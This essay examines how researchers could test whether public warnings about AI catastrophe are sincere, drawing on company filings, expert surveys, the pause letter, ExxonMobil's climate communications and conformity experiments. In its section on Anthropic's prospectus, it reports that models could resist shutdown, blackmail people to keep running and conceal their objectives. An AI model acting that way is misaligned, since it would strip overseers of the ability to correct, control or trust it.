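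### Two studies of company documents

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) applied most of this procedure to companies. They took the 100 largest listed companies in the world by market value on 15 December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They gathered 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and checked them against a list of 24 risks from AI. Language models did the first sorting, and people reviewed every classification. A company "acknowledged" a risk if it publicly recognised that the risk existed or mattered, even if it described no response. The researchers also invited the companies to correct mistakes, and 16 replied.

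Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. To estimate the share among the largest 1,000, the researchers counted each randomly drawn company nine times, because it represented nine companies of its size. The estimate was 62%, plus or minus about eight percentage points. A search for statements about AI risk would have missed all the companies that acknowledged none.

Developers of general-purpose AI, such as Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, acknowledged the most risks. The 13 developers among the 100 largest companies acknowledged an average of 8.1 of the 24 risks, compared with 3.0 for companies that use AI in their products or operations. This difference alone fits several explanations. Companies that build AI may know more about its dangers, gain from talking about them, or have more AI to report on.

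The specific risks that companies acknowledged are more informative. Eleven of the 13 developers acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against the goals of the people who make or use them. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged the danger of developers racing each other at the expense of safety, although a panel of 272 experts had rated it among the most severe. If doom stories impress investors, as Marx and Ng argue, it is surprising that these developers put so little of them in documents that investors read. Lawyers may have influenced this, since what a company says in an annual report can be used against it later. The same executives might therefore speak differently elsewhere. The sample also excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies at the centre of the dispute, because they had no listed shares when Saeri and colleagues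 drew it.

A useful addition to the coding sheet is how specific each statement is. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) graded the specificity of what British listed companies wrote about AI in 9,821 annual reports. The lowest grade, boilerplate, covers sentences that any company could print, such as "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business". A moderate passage names an area of risk, such as new regulation, without explaining how it could hurt the company or what the company is doing about it. A substantive passage explains both. Their example is a company that set aside £5 million to bring three AI systems into line with European law by a stated date.

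The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of the 2025 reports earned the top grade. That figure is low partly because each report received the grade that most of its passages had, so one detailed passage among several vague ones did not raise the grade. Still, most of the growth was in language that commits a company to very little. Mentions tripled in 2024, the first full reporting year after ChatGPT came out. Companies may have become worried, or they may have been copying one another's reports.

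Jaworski and Sutton used a language model for the grading and had one person check a sample of 474 passages. With only one human coder, they could not measure agreement between coders. The model found 97% of the passages that the checker considered to be about risk, and 82% of the passages it flagged were correct. The checker reviewed every disagreement with the model before finalizing the answers, which may have inflated those scores slightly. In the rarest category, harm that AI had already caused, the model flagged 40 passages in the sample, all incorrectly. The researchers then reviewed by hand every passage the model had flagged in this category across the whole collection, and were left with seven reports. Anyone who uses a language model to find rare warnings of catastrophe should expect to check every flagged passage by hand.

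They also counted documents instead of companies, and some companies filed more than one version of a report. This made almost no difference to their results (41.6% of companies mentioned AI risk in 2025, compared with 41.2% of documents). Counting documents could make a large difference in a study of individual speakers, because an executive who repeated one warning in 30 interviews would count as 30 people.

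### Comparing leaders and staff

The simplest test of motive is to compare people with different stakes. If commercial interest produces the warnings, people who gain more from AI should warn more.

Lovely tried this with company leaders in late 2024. By then the AI boom had made the largest technology companies much richer, with Nvidia's value rising from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years. Lovely reasoned that if fear of extinction sold AI, their leaders should be spreading it. Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said that AI could lead to human extinction, but among the current leaders of the technology giants, only Elon Musk had said anything so explicit. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it "overhyped". Tim Cook of Apple called for regulation but did not answer a question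 about extinction. Lovely also looked for statements by Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and the head of the chipmaker TSMC and found none, so a search for warnings alone would have missed them both.

This is good evidence against the idea that technology companies in general benefit from alarm about AI, but weaker evidence against the narrower suspicion that AI labs do. A company that sells chips or advertising has more to lose than a lab if the public turns against AI. If the narrower suspicion were right, the labs would warn and the large technology companies would reassure, which is what Lovely found. Some lab leaders were also worried about AI before they had a company to promote, so their stakes and their beliefs are hard to separate.

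The result can also depend on which quotation the researcher picks. Lovely cites Satya Nadella of Microsoft saying in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. A reader's comment under the article quotes an interview from four months earlier, in which Nadella said runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened. A coder might record a reassurance or a mild warning, depending on which quotation they had. Someone repeating the comparison should code every statement each person made in a fixed period.

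The date of a statement also matters. Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", but by November 2023 he was saying he did not think we would all go extinct. Lovely suggested that investors, lawyers and regulators had pushed lab leaders towards more optimistic language as their companies grew. Altman's support in September 2026 for a slowdown doesn't fit that trend, so either the pressures changed or something else outweighed them.

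Surveys can compare ordinary staff, who rarely make public statements at all. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average answers to three of them were:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
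| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Industry staff were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, but the gap of 0.3 points is too small to be reliable evidence that working for a company doesn't make people exaggerate the danger. The averages fit groups of about 7 safety researchers, 55 academics and 14 people in industry, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance among so few people. "Industry" also includes engineers at any kind of company, and most of them probably have no more to gain from warnings about extinction than academics do.

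The gap between the safety researchers and everyone else is much too large to dismiss in the same way, but its cause is less clear. People who think AI could be catastrophic are more likely to take up safety research, and once they do, their jobs depend on others taking the danger seriously. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had also come through the same Cambridge fellowship programme, which funded the survey, and they may have influenced one another. Field puts more weight on differences in knowledge. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation, were less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23), and the causation could run either way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it.

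### Are unaffiliated experts as worried?

Alexander's main evidence for his claim about unaffiliated experts comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. All the respondents had published at leading AI venues, and most were academics. According to Alexander, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

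These answers are hard to reconcile with the claim that industry interest explains all of the concern. Most respondents had no AI company to promote. They weren't making public statements, so sounding alarmed would have gained them little attention or promotion.

Alexander's other evidence is weaker because he chose people who had already warned. He names Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and several former employees of AI companies, and says there are dozens more. He concludes that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders or people who have left. To support this claim about rates, he would need to know how many people in each group said nothing. Hinton is also an awkward example of an outsider, since he worked at Google until 2023, when he left to warn about AI.

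Showing that outsiders are "just as" worried requires comparing answers to the same question. AI Impacts compared industry and academic researchers in its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Its *FAQ* on the survey's methods reports that both groups gave a median chance of at least 5% to extinction or a similar outcome. This rules out the possibility that only people in industry are worried, but because 5% is a minimum, one group could still be far more worried than the other. Industry respondents also don't necessarily work at companies that build the most advanced models.

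Respondents may also differ from the people who ignored the survey. About 15% of those invited in 2023 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that on one version of the extinction question, 47% of respondents gave a chance above 10%. If everyone who ignored the invitation would have answered 10% or less, the share among all invited researchers would be 7%. If they would all have answered above 10%, it would be 92%. Neither extreme is believable. A more realistic worry is that concerned researchers were twice as likely to respond, in which case the share would be about 31%.

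Some evidence suggests the bias was smaller than that. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of the people who began the survey finished it, so few can have quit at the questions about extinction. AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so were unlikely to have taken part because of strong views on them. Their median was 5%, the same as everyone else's.

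That last result is ambiguous, because someone who has barely thought about a question may write 5% to mean "unlikely". Grace and colleagues also found that the share of respondents who gave a chance above 10% ranged from 41% to 51%, depending on which of three similar questions they saw. They cite an experiment in which members of the public gave estimates of the same risk that differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked. The survey is better evidence that many AI researchers don't dismiss the danger than of how likely they think it is.

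A researcher's belief that AI might cause a catastrophe is also weak evidence that they would endorse the public warnings. In the 2023 survey, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. A professor can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still think most newspaper coverage of the risk is wrong.

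Academics have interests too. They want their colleagues' approval, and they need grants, some of which come from AI companies and others from foundations concerned about AI. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund work on AI safety, funded the 2023 survey. AI Impacts replies that it spent much of its budget on paying people to respond, which would be odd if it wanted a biased sample. Anonymity doesn't remove the influence that funders and colleagues may have had on respondents' opinions, even when a survey disguises each answer from the researchers.

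Even a perfect match between the two groups could hide a commercial motive, because people choose their employers. Suppose the academics believe the danger is a 6 on the 10-point scale and say so. Researchers who are slightly less alarmed may be more willing to take a job building AI, so suppose the lab staff believe it is a 5 but say 6 because alarm is good for the company. The reverse is just as possible. Anthropic attracts people who are unusually worried about AI, so its staff could sound more alarmed than academics without exaggerating.

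## Testing for policy-motivated signalling by comparing audiences

An observer can compare what one person tells different audiences, which avoids the problem that people choose their employers. Someone who picks her words to influence laws has a reason to sound more alarmed in front of legislators and voters than in front of investors or colleagues, and to speak up when a decision is near. A sincere speaker would describe the same danger to every audience, and would change her description only when her beliefs changed.

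The campaigner from the earlier example, who believes the danger is a 4, would say 6 to a committee but 4 to a colleague he trusted not to repeat it. Legislators and their staff can read interviews and watch conference talks, so a careful campaigner says 6 wherever someone might record him. A consistent public record is therefore only weak evidence of sincerity. The most useful comparisons include something the speaker didn't expect outsiders to read.

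### Matching the statements

The researcher starts with the list of people and the coding sheet from the previous section and sorts each person's statements by audience: legislators and regulators, the general public, investors, and colleagues. She then compares only statements the same person made on the same topic in the same month.

Matching by topic matters because a chief executive may discuss lost jobs with investors and loss of control with senators. The senators would then hear a scarier answer only because they asked about a scarier topic. Matching by month matters because people change their minds. Suppose an executive rates the danger a 4 in spring and, after a bad security incident, an 8 in autumn. If she happens to meet investors mostly in spring and legislators mostly in autumn, she will sound more alarmed to legislators even though she tells everyone exactly what she thinks.

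| Audience | Talks in spring (she says 4) | Talks in autumn (she says 8) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Legislators | 1 | 3 | 7 |

Over the whole year she seems to add 2 points for legislators. Within each season the gap is zero.

For each matched pair, the researcher compares strength and emphasis. Strength covers how bad the outcome would be, how likely it is and how soon it could come. Emphasis covers how much space the danger gets, how early it appears, what is said alongside it, and whether the speaker asserts it directly ("we believe") or attributes it to others ("some researchers have warned"). Emphasis can change a lot while strength stays the same. For example, in September 2025 Dario Amodei told a summit in Washington that there was a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of it going very well, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO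 Dario Amodei*. He could open with the 25% for a senator and with the 75% for a fund manager without changing his estimate.

Which audience hears the most alarm also helps identify the motive. Someone who warns to influence policy should sound most alarmed in front of legislators and the public. If Andrew Ng is right that talk of doom impresses investors, someone who warns to attract investment should sound at least as alarmed to investors as to anyone else. Someone who warns to please her colleagues would sound most alarmed among them.

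### Why people signed the pause letter

Researchers can also ask people whether they spoke for effect. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 50,000 people signed it in under two months. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked some of the earliest signers why they had signed. They wrote the paper for a course, and it did not go through peer review.

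They emailed the first hundred signers with public addresses and nearly every early signer connected with MIT. Their 143 emails led to 37 contributions, some through online forms, and they interviewed 21 people.

Almost none of these signers had much hope for a pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, didn't believe any signer had expected one. Many also disagreed with the text. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons.

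These signatories signed because of the effect the letter might have. Some were thinking of its effect on developers. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought it gave "some cover" to companies that wanted to be cautious but feared falling behind. Others wanted to reach regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would. Joe Kwon, a researcher, said he would be happy even if the pause failed, as long as the letter drew public attention to the risks and to proposed rules. Baeza-Yates had noticed that the famous names at the top gave the letter a good chance of having an effect.

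Vardi signed the text for its effect while rejecting most of what it said, which is about as direct as evidence of policy-motivated signalling gets. Because people can only sign or not sign, a signer who puts the danger at 3 looks the same on the list as one who puts it at 9. A journalist who took the list for a count of people expecting catastrophe would have been badly wrong.

But the signers' worry was sincere. All who replied thought that companies were developing AI too fast, though they mostly feared different things from the people who wrote the letter, such as disinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies. Vardi said that doomsday "is not upon us" and that people should deal with the dangers already present. So whether he counts as exaggerating depends on which claim the researcher codes. His signature was much stronger than his stated belief on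 "AI could escape human control", but it matched what he told the interviewer on "governments should not leave AI to the free market".

The format also explains some of this. Benjamin Rosman, another signer, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document and that on average it was close to what he believed. Someone who tolerates an overstatement in a text that other people drafted might never write one himself, so the study is better evidence about joint letters than about essays and interviews.

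The numbers are weak evidence. About three-quarters of the people contacted did not contribute. If all of them had signed in the hope of a pause, a large majority of those contacted would have signed for that reason. Signers who felt uneasy about the letter may also have been the most eager to explain themselves. Struckman and Kupiec describe the sample as exceptionally small and biased, and they report reasons with words like "many" and "several" instead of counts.

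People also tend to describe their own motives flatteringly. Most of the conversations took place in late April and early May 2023, when the labs had not paused, and saying "I never expected them to" is less embarrassing than admitting to a failed hope. Signers also had more reason to mention a respectable motive, such as wanting to alert the public, than to say they joined because their friends had or because they liked seeing their names near Elon Musk's. The interviewees also read and approved the way the paper presented them. Vardi's remark is more believable than most because it doesn't obviously make him look good.

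### The ExxonMobil comparison

Documents that people wrote long before anyone asked about their motives are harder to change afterwards to make those motives look better. The best model for using such documents comes from research on the oil company ExxonMobil. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) compared 187 documents about climate change that the company and its predecessors, Exxon and Mobil, had produced for different readers. The most public were advertorials in The New York Times, paid advertisements that look like opinion articles.

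The two researchers recorded whether each document acknowledged or doubted that global warming was real and caused by humans. One coded every document, and both independently coded a random sample of 36. They agreed on the overall position of 89% of the sample, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.85.

| Type of document | Number | Took a position | Of those, acknowledged human-caused warming |
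|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Other publications, such as speeches and reports | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Of the advertorials that took a position, 81% expressed only doubt. Supran and Oreskes concluded that ExxonMobil had misled the public.

The 80% for internal documents depends on a judgement about when doubt was reasonable. Most of those documents date from before 1990, when scientists were still arguing about whether warming had begun. The researchers therefore did not count doubt about whether warming was real in documents from 1990 or earlier, or doubt about the human role in documents from 1995 or earlier, the years when the UN's climate panel reached its conclusions on each point. Without this allowance, only 17% of the internal documents acknowledged warming outright, and 61% both acknowledged and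 doubted it. Even without it, 78% of internal documents acknowledged human-caused warming at least in part, compared with 19% of advertorials.

ExxonMobil objected that the comparison conflated two companies. Exxon and Mobil were separate until 1999, the internal documents came mainly from Exxon, and Mobil had placed the advertorials that ran before the merger. This objection is fair to raise against any such study, because a disagreement between two companies doesn't show that either one was deceptive. In a 2020 addendum, Supran and Oreskes replied that Mobil had also been doing mainstream climate research while it ran advertorials challenging that research, and that the merged company continued to publish doubt. They also searched a much larger set of 1,448 advertisements. Of those from 1989 to 2004 that took a position, 72% expressed doubt, slightly less than in the original sample.

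The dates also matched poorly, since only four of the 20 internal documents that took a position came from the years of the original advertorials. The peer-reviewed papers don't have this problem, because they contradicted advertorials from the same years.

A later paper by Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections* (2023), assessed how good the company's private knowledge was, using 16 temperature projections found in seven internal memos and five scientific papers. Depending on the method, between 63% and 83% of the projections accurately predicted later warming, which made them about as good as independent projections. Supran and Oreskes have advised on some lawsuits against oil companies, so a sceptic might want to recheck their coding, which is possible because they published quotations for each document.

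Two parts of this method have no equivalent for AI. The researchers could use the UN panel's reports to set a date after which doubt became unreasonable, but nobody can name such a date for the claim that AI could cause human extinction. Temperature measurements eventually showed whether the private projections were right, but AI warnings mostly concern things that haven't happened. The
 accusation is also different, because ExxonMobil made a danger look smaller in public than in private, while critics accuse the AI labs of making one look bigger. If the critics are right, the labs' internal documents should describe less danger than their public essays do.

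### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that an American company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. This let outsiders read a long statement about AI risk that the company had written for investors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that risk factors filled 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing of Anthropic's rival SpaceX.

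The page count is weak evidence because companies have to disclose what could hurt investors. Jay Ritter, a finance professor, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). If shareholders later sue, a company can point to the dangers it listed but may have to explain why it left others out. Anthropic's chief executive had publicly put the chance of disaster at 25%, so the company could hardly have omitted extinction even if all its managers had privately thought the idea absurd.

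The difference in emphasis is more informative. In the filing, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. According to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* (roughly, "Anthropic goes public and warns investors"), a Greek report that draws on Politico, the company attributes such warnings to researchers and policymakers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that the company also acknowledges the concern "within our organization". About seven weeks earlier, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, was much blunter when he backed Coxon's warning. The State of AI, a small news site, reported that he wrote "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and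 that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely for his newsletter thezvi, thinks Anthropic plays the danger down "quite a lot". He found that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, always in the passive voice, and treats alignment as a mostly ordinary engineering problem. He also thinks the company understates how much it would be willing to sacrifice for safety. In his view, it wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

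Nolan had almost the opposite reaction and called the section "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company trying to go public. Both can be right, because they are comparing it with different things. Next to other companies' prospectuses, Anthropic's is extraordinary. Next to what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere, it is restrained. To test for a policy motive, the second comparison is the one that matters. (Mowshowitz thinks AI might kill everyone, so he may be quick to find a document too calm. Coders who didn't know the source of each passage would be a better check than either reader.)

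The restraint is also selective. Anthropic is vaguer with investors about extinction than about other risks, where it makes specific and unflattering admissions. It tells them that models could resist shutdown or blackmail people to keep running, that models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that the company may therefore become worse at measuring how well aligned they are.

Anthropic does present itself as cautious. Its founders call the company "deeply values-driven" in their letter to shareholders, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) read the document as suggesting that Anthropic is the company best placed to handle the risk. This fits the PitchBook analyst's idea that labs attract investors by looking like the safest bet. It fits less well with the idea that warnings of doom attract investors, as do the annual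 reports of the listed AI developers. However, investors also read newspapers, so a company could leave the frightening claims to its public essays and still reach them.

If the prospectus is calmer than what Anthropic's leaders tell the public, the leaders may be overstating the danger in public to influence policy, or they may mean what they say in Washington and soften it for investors. Suppose a coder rated the level of alarm as 8 in the Washington version and 5 in the investors' version. The company's real view might be 8, 5, or somewhere in between. The gap would show that at least one audience didn't get a strictly sincere report, but not which one.

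Before the filing, The State of AI pointed out that Anthropic had been able to discuss existential risk for five years with few consequences, and would now have to describe it in a document that its officers and directors sign. The legal risk of lying in that document is a reason to trust the investors' version, but the threat of a lawsuit mainly discourages a company from hiding risks and does little to stop it from overstating them. Legal caution should therefore have made the warnings stronger. If they came out weaker anyway, the lawyers presumably thought a general sentence about existential risk was enough protection.

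The comparison also breaks every matching rule to some degree. Amodei gave his 25% figure 13 months before the filing. Hubinger's post was closer in time, but he is one employee, and ExxonMobil's objection about separate speakers also applies to him. Nobody knows how much of the prospectus Amodei wrote. Weeks before the prospectus appeared, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the company's lawyers would handle that section.

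Public warnings may also harm the company that issues them. Newsbeast reports that Anthropic lists its executives' public statements as a business risk, because officials who dislike them could respond with investigations, lost government contracts or unfavourable visa decisions.

### Private emails from Musk v. OpenAI

Internal documents could show which version a company believes. Outsiders have seen few from AI labs, but Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some of its founders' early emails public. At least one can be roughly compared with a public statement, Sam Altman's 2015 warning about superhuman AI. In May of that year, he wrote privately to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

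Altman would have had little reason to write about stopping AI if he had thought it harmless, so the email is some evidence against the claim that he made up the danger for a public audience. It also shows a competitive motive, which is relevant to judging his later warnings.

It isn't a confidential answer of the kind described earlier, though. Altman wanted Musk's support for a new laboratory, and Musk was already warning people about AI. Agreeing with him was good salesmanship. An email to someone with nothing to offer would be better evidence. The lawyers in a dispute also choose which messages to put in front of a judge, so the collection is not a fair sample of what the founders wrote. And an email from 2015 can't tell us whether Altman exaggerated in 2026. (Lobbying records show another side of what companies say away from the public, but they are more useful for working out who gains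 from a rule.)

### Changing the words without changing the claim

People often adapt to their listeners without deceiving anyone. A doctor tells a patient that a lump needs to come out this week and sends a colleague the measurements. The head of safety who believes the danger is a 6 might talk to a senator about testing laws, to an engineer about methods for reading a model's internal workings, and to an investor about lawsuits. A prospectus covers how shareholders could lose money, so Anthropic ends many of its warnings there with harm to its business. It would be unfair to conclude from this that the company cares more about its business than about humanity.

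A reasonable way to separate adapting to an audience from signalling is to imagine that the listeners compare what they heard. If a senator who read the speaker's remarks to an investor would think the danger smaller than she had been told, the speaker has changed the claim, which suggests signalling. If she would only find the remarks dull, the speaker has just adapted the subject or style.

ExxonMobil fails this test because newspaper readers would have felt misled if they had also seen what the company helped write for its industry. In 1997, Mobil claimed in a newspaper advertorial that scientists could not predict with certainty whether temperatures would increase. Two years earlier, Mobil had helped write an industry primer that rejected the contrarian arguments against human-caused warming as unconvincing.

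Anthropic's case is less clear. "AI could pose existential risks" and "there is a 25% chance that this goes really, really badly" are compatible, because "could" covers both 1% and 25%. An investor who had read only the first statement might still be surprised by the second. The prospectus would then be using the coarse language that Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts. Whether that is adapting the message or playing down the risk depends on whether investors need the number. It probably matters little to someone deciding whether to buy the shares, since a catastrophe that kills everybody would ruin every other investment too.

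Researchers can make the note-swapping test less subjective by recruiting readers to judge the passages. One group could read the passages meant for legislators and another the passages meant for investors, with the names removed, and both could estimate the probability of catastrophe that the author seems to have in mind. If the two groups gave similar estimates, the passages would differ mostly in style.

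### Speaking up when a decision is near

A speaker who wants to change a law should speak out most just before a vote on it. ExxonMobil is again the clearest case. Supran and Oreskes found nine advertorials from 1997 that promoted doubt, and governments negotiated the Kyoto climate treaty that year. In one of them Mobil wrote, "Let's not rush to a decision at Kyoto." A company chooses when to buy an advertisement, so the timing is some evidence of its aims. The timing of an executive's answer to a reporter the day before a vote is weaker evidence, because the reporter chose the day. A study of timing should therefore count essays, open letters and advertisements separately from answers to questions.

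Hearings and warnings can also have a common cause. If an AI system breaks into another company's computers, legislators call a hearing and researchers become more worried. Warnings will then cluster around the hearing even if the researchers don't care about the law. Comparing audiences over time can correct for this. For example, such an incident might raise everyone's belief by 1 point in the month before a vote, while the campaigner adds another 2 points for legislators because the vote is close.

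| | A month earlier | Just before the vote | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigner to colleagues | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Campaigner to legislators | 6 | 9 | +3 |
| Sincere speaker to colleagues | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| Sincere speaker to legislators | 6 | 7 | +1 |

The incident raises all four ratings by 1. Subtracting each speaker's change among colleagues from the change among legislators leaves 2 points for the campaigner and 0 for the sincere speaker. This works only if the campaigner is honest with his colleagues and the incident worries him equally in both settings.

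The researcher has to fix the list of decisions before looking at the warnings, because Congress, a state legislature or the EU is almost always about to decide something about AI. With one decision a month and a two-week window before each, 46% of the days in a year would count as "just before a decision". Nearly half of all warnings would look well timed even if the speakers picked their dates at random.

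The autumn of 2026 is a poor time to run the test, because each explanation for a warning fits some recent event. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft of its prospectus. In September, after the summer's security incidents, Amodei called for a slowdown. The public filing followed in October, just over a week before the midterm elections.

Looking at what the same speakers say after a committee vote would be more informative. A campaigner then has less reason to keep adding points, so his warnings should become milder until the next bill. The vote would give a speaker who was really frightened by the incidents no reason to calm down.

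## Testing for conformity with anonymous answers and the order of signatures

The most direct test of conformity is to hide people's answers from their group. A conformist who spends all her time among the same colleagues may give every audience the same warning, both before and after a vote, so comparing audiences would make her look sincere. She would answer differently only if her colleagues couldn't see what she said.

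### Why people say what their group approves of

In *A Theory of Conformity* (1994), the economist Douglas Bernheim assumed that people want approval and that others infer their views from their behaviour and judge them accordingly. If approval matters enough, people with different views behave identically, because even a small departure from the norm makes others suspect a large disagreement. Only people with extreme views refuse to conform. A team whose members privately rate the danger of AI anywhere from 4 to 9 might therefore all say 7, while a colleague who rates it 1 says so and accepts the disapproval.

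Timur Kuran, another economist, uses the term "preference falsification" for misstating what you want because of social pressure. He was especially interested in how it affects groups. If everyone hides their doubts, each person thinks the others have none, and the group can appear to agree long after most members have changed their minds. For example, researchers found that young men in Saudi Arabia underestimated how many of their peers supported women working outside the home. Married men who learned the true figure became more willing to let their wives take a job.

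People can also conform for unselfish reasons. In Stephen Morris's model in *Political Correctness* (2001), an adviser who wants the listener to make good decisions may still hide an unwelcome truth, because telling it would make her look biased and the listener would ignore her next time. A safety researcher who got a reassuring experimental result might play it down for the same reason, if she expected her team to conclude that she no longer cared about safety.

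Under these theories, conformity can make people more or less alarmed, depending on which answer their group approves of. When Field asked AI experts whether people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, safety researchers gave an average of 1.29 on a five-point scale, where 1 is strong disagreement. Academics gave 2.93 and industry staff 2.71. Someone who says "we could just switch it off" will probably meet more disapproval among safety researchers than in the other two groups.

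Employers can also pressure people to stay silent. In 2024 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

### Braghieri's experiment on students

Braghieri (2021), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, measured how much an audience of peers changes what people say. In late 2019 he recruited students at the University of California Santa Barbara for a short online survey, in which they rated their agreement with 15 statements from 0 to 10. Ten statements were on sensitive subjects, such as reparations for slavery and trigger warnings in classes. The other five were placebos, for which neither agreeing nor disagreeing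 was clearly more acceptable on campus. An earlier survey of other students had shown which subjects were sensitive and which side was acceptable.

Braghieri assigned the students to two groups at random. He promised one group that their answers would remain anonymous and that about 200 fellow students would see only the totals. He told the other group that those students would see each person's individual answers, and added that there was no need to give a name because the laboratory already had it. (In fact he removed all names before sharing anything.)

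On the sensitive statements, the students who expected an audience gave answers 0.24 standard deviations closer to the acceptable side. That was about half a point on the scale, or a quarter of the gap between liberal students and everyone else in the anonymous group. The placebo answers did not differ significantly, which makes it less likely that the instructions had simply made people answer more or less carefully.

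Students who disagreed with the campus norm changed their answers the most. Moderates and conservatives changed theirs considerably more than liberals did, as the formula g = w(n − b) predicts, because people who already agree with the group don't need to change their answers to match it. The political gap between the two groups was one and a half times as large in the anonymous answers as in the public ones.

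Braghieri also measured how much a listener could learn from the answers. He couldn't observe private beliefs, so he used facts that ought to correlate with them: whether a student identified as liberal, how much of a possible $100 prize they would give to a women's organisation, and whether they later backed an anonymous petition for compulsory training on sexual harassment. He calculated how much a student's answers reduced uncertainty about each fact, a quantity known as mutual information. It was 25% to 50% lower for the public answers.

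The final version, Braghieri (2024), appeared in the *American Economic Review*. According to Orlando in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, it added a second campus, the University of California San Diego, and put the loss at 30% to 50%.

Listeners can't recover this information by subtracting half a point from everyone's answer. Suppose every member of an AI team moves 0.6 of the way from her own view to a norm of 8. A colleague who knows this can work backwards from a public 6 to a private 3. But suppose only half the team does this and the other half doesn't care about approval. A 6 might now come from a conformist who believes 3 or from a sincere speaker who believes 6. Braghieri calls this scrambling, and in his experiment it accounted for most of the lost information and was a larger problem than people giving similar answers.

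His students weren't good at inferring private views from public answers either. He paid a separate group to predict the results, and they judged the average effect fairly well, but most failed to see that political views determined who changed their answers. As a result, they read too much into what their classmates said in public. Outsiders reading interviews with AI researchers would probably do worse, because they know much less about the researchers' office politics.

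### Running it on AI staff

Researchers could repeat this experiment in AI companies with a few changes. They would first ask some employees which answers their team approves of, and then give other employees a mix of sensitive statements and placebos. A sensitive statement might be "AI has at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction", and a placebo might be "AI models will be cheaper to run next year". Half the employees would answer anonymously. The others would expect a few hundred colleagues to see their individual answers.

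The audience should not include anyone who can affect a respondent's pay or promotion. Otherwise the experiment would measure career concerns and conformity together. Policy motives would matter less, because both groups would know that outsiders might read the totals.

The researchers would have to analyse each kind of team separately. If an audience raised the safety team's answers by 1 point and lowered a product team's by 1 point, the company average would not change, and someone who looked only at that average would conclude that nobody conforms.

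A simple comparison of two averages needs about 540 people, or 270 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as Braghieri's. Braghieri planned on about 300 for his first experiment. A survey could realistically reach several hundred employees at the largest labs, if management allows it. But hinting to half of them that their names are known could make them distrust later surveys.

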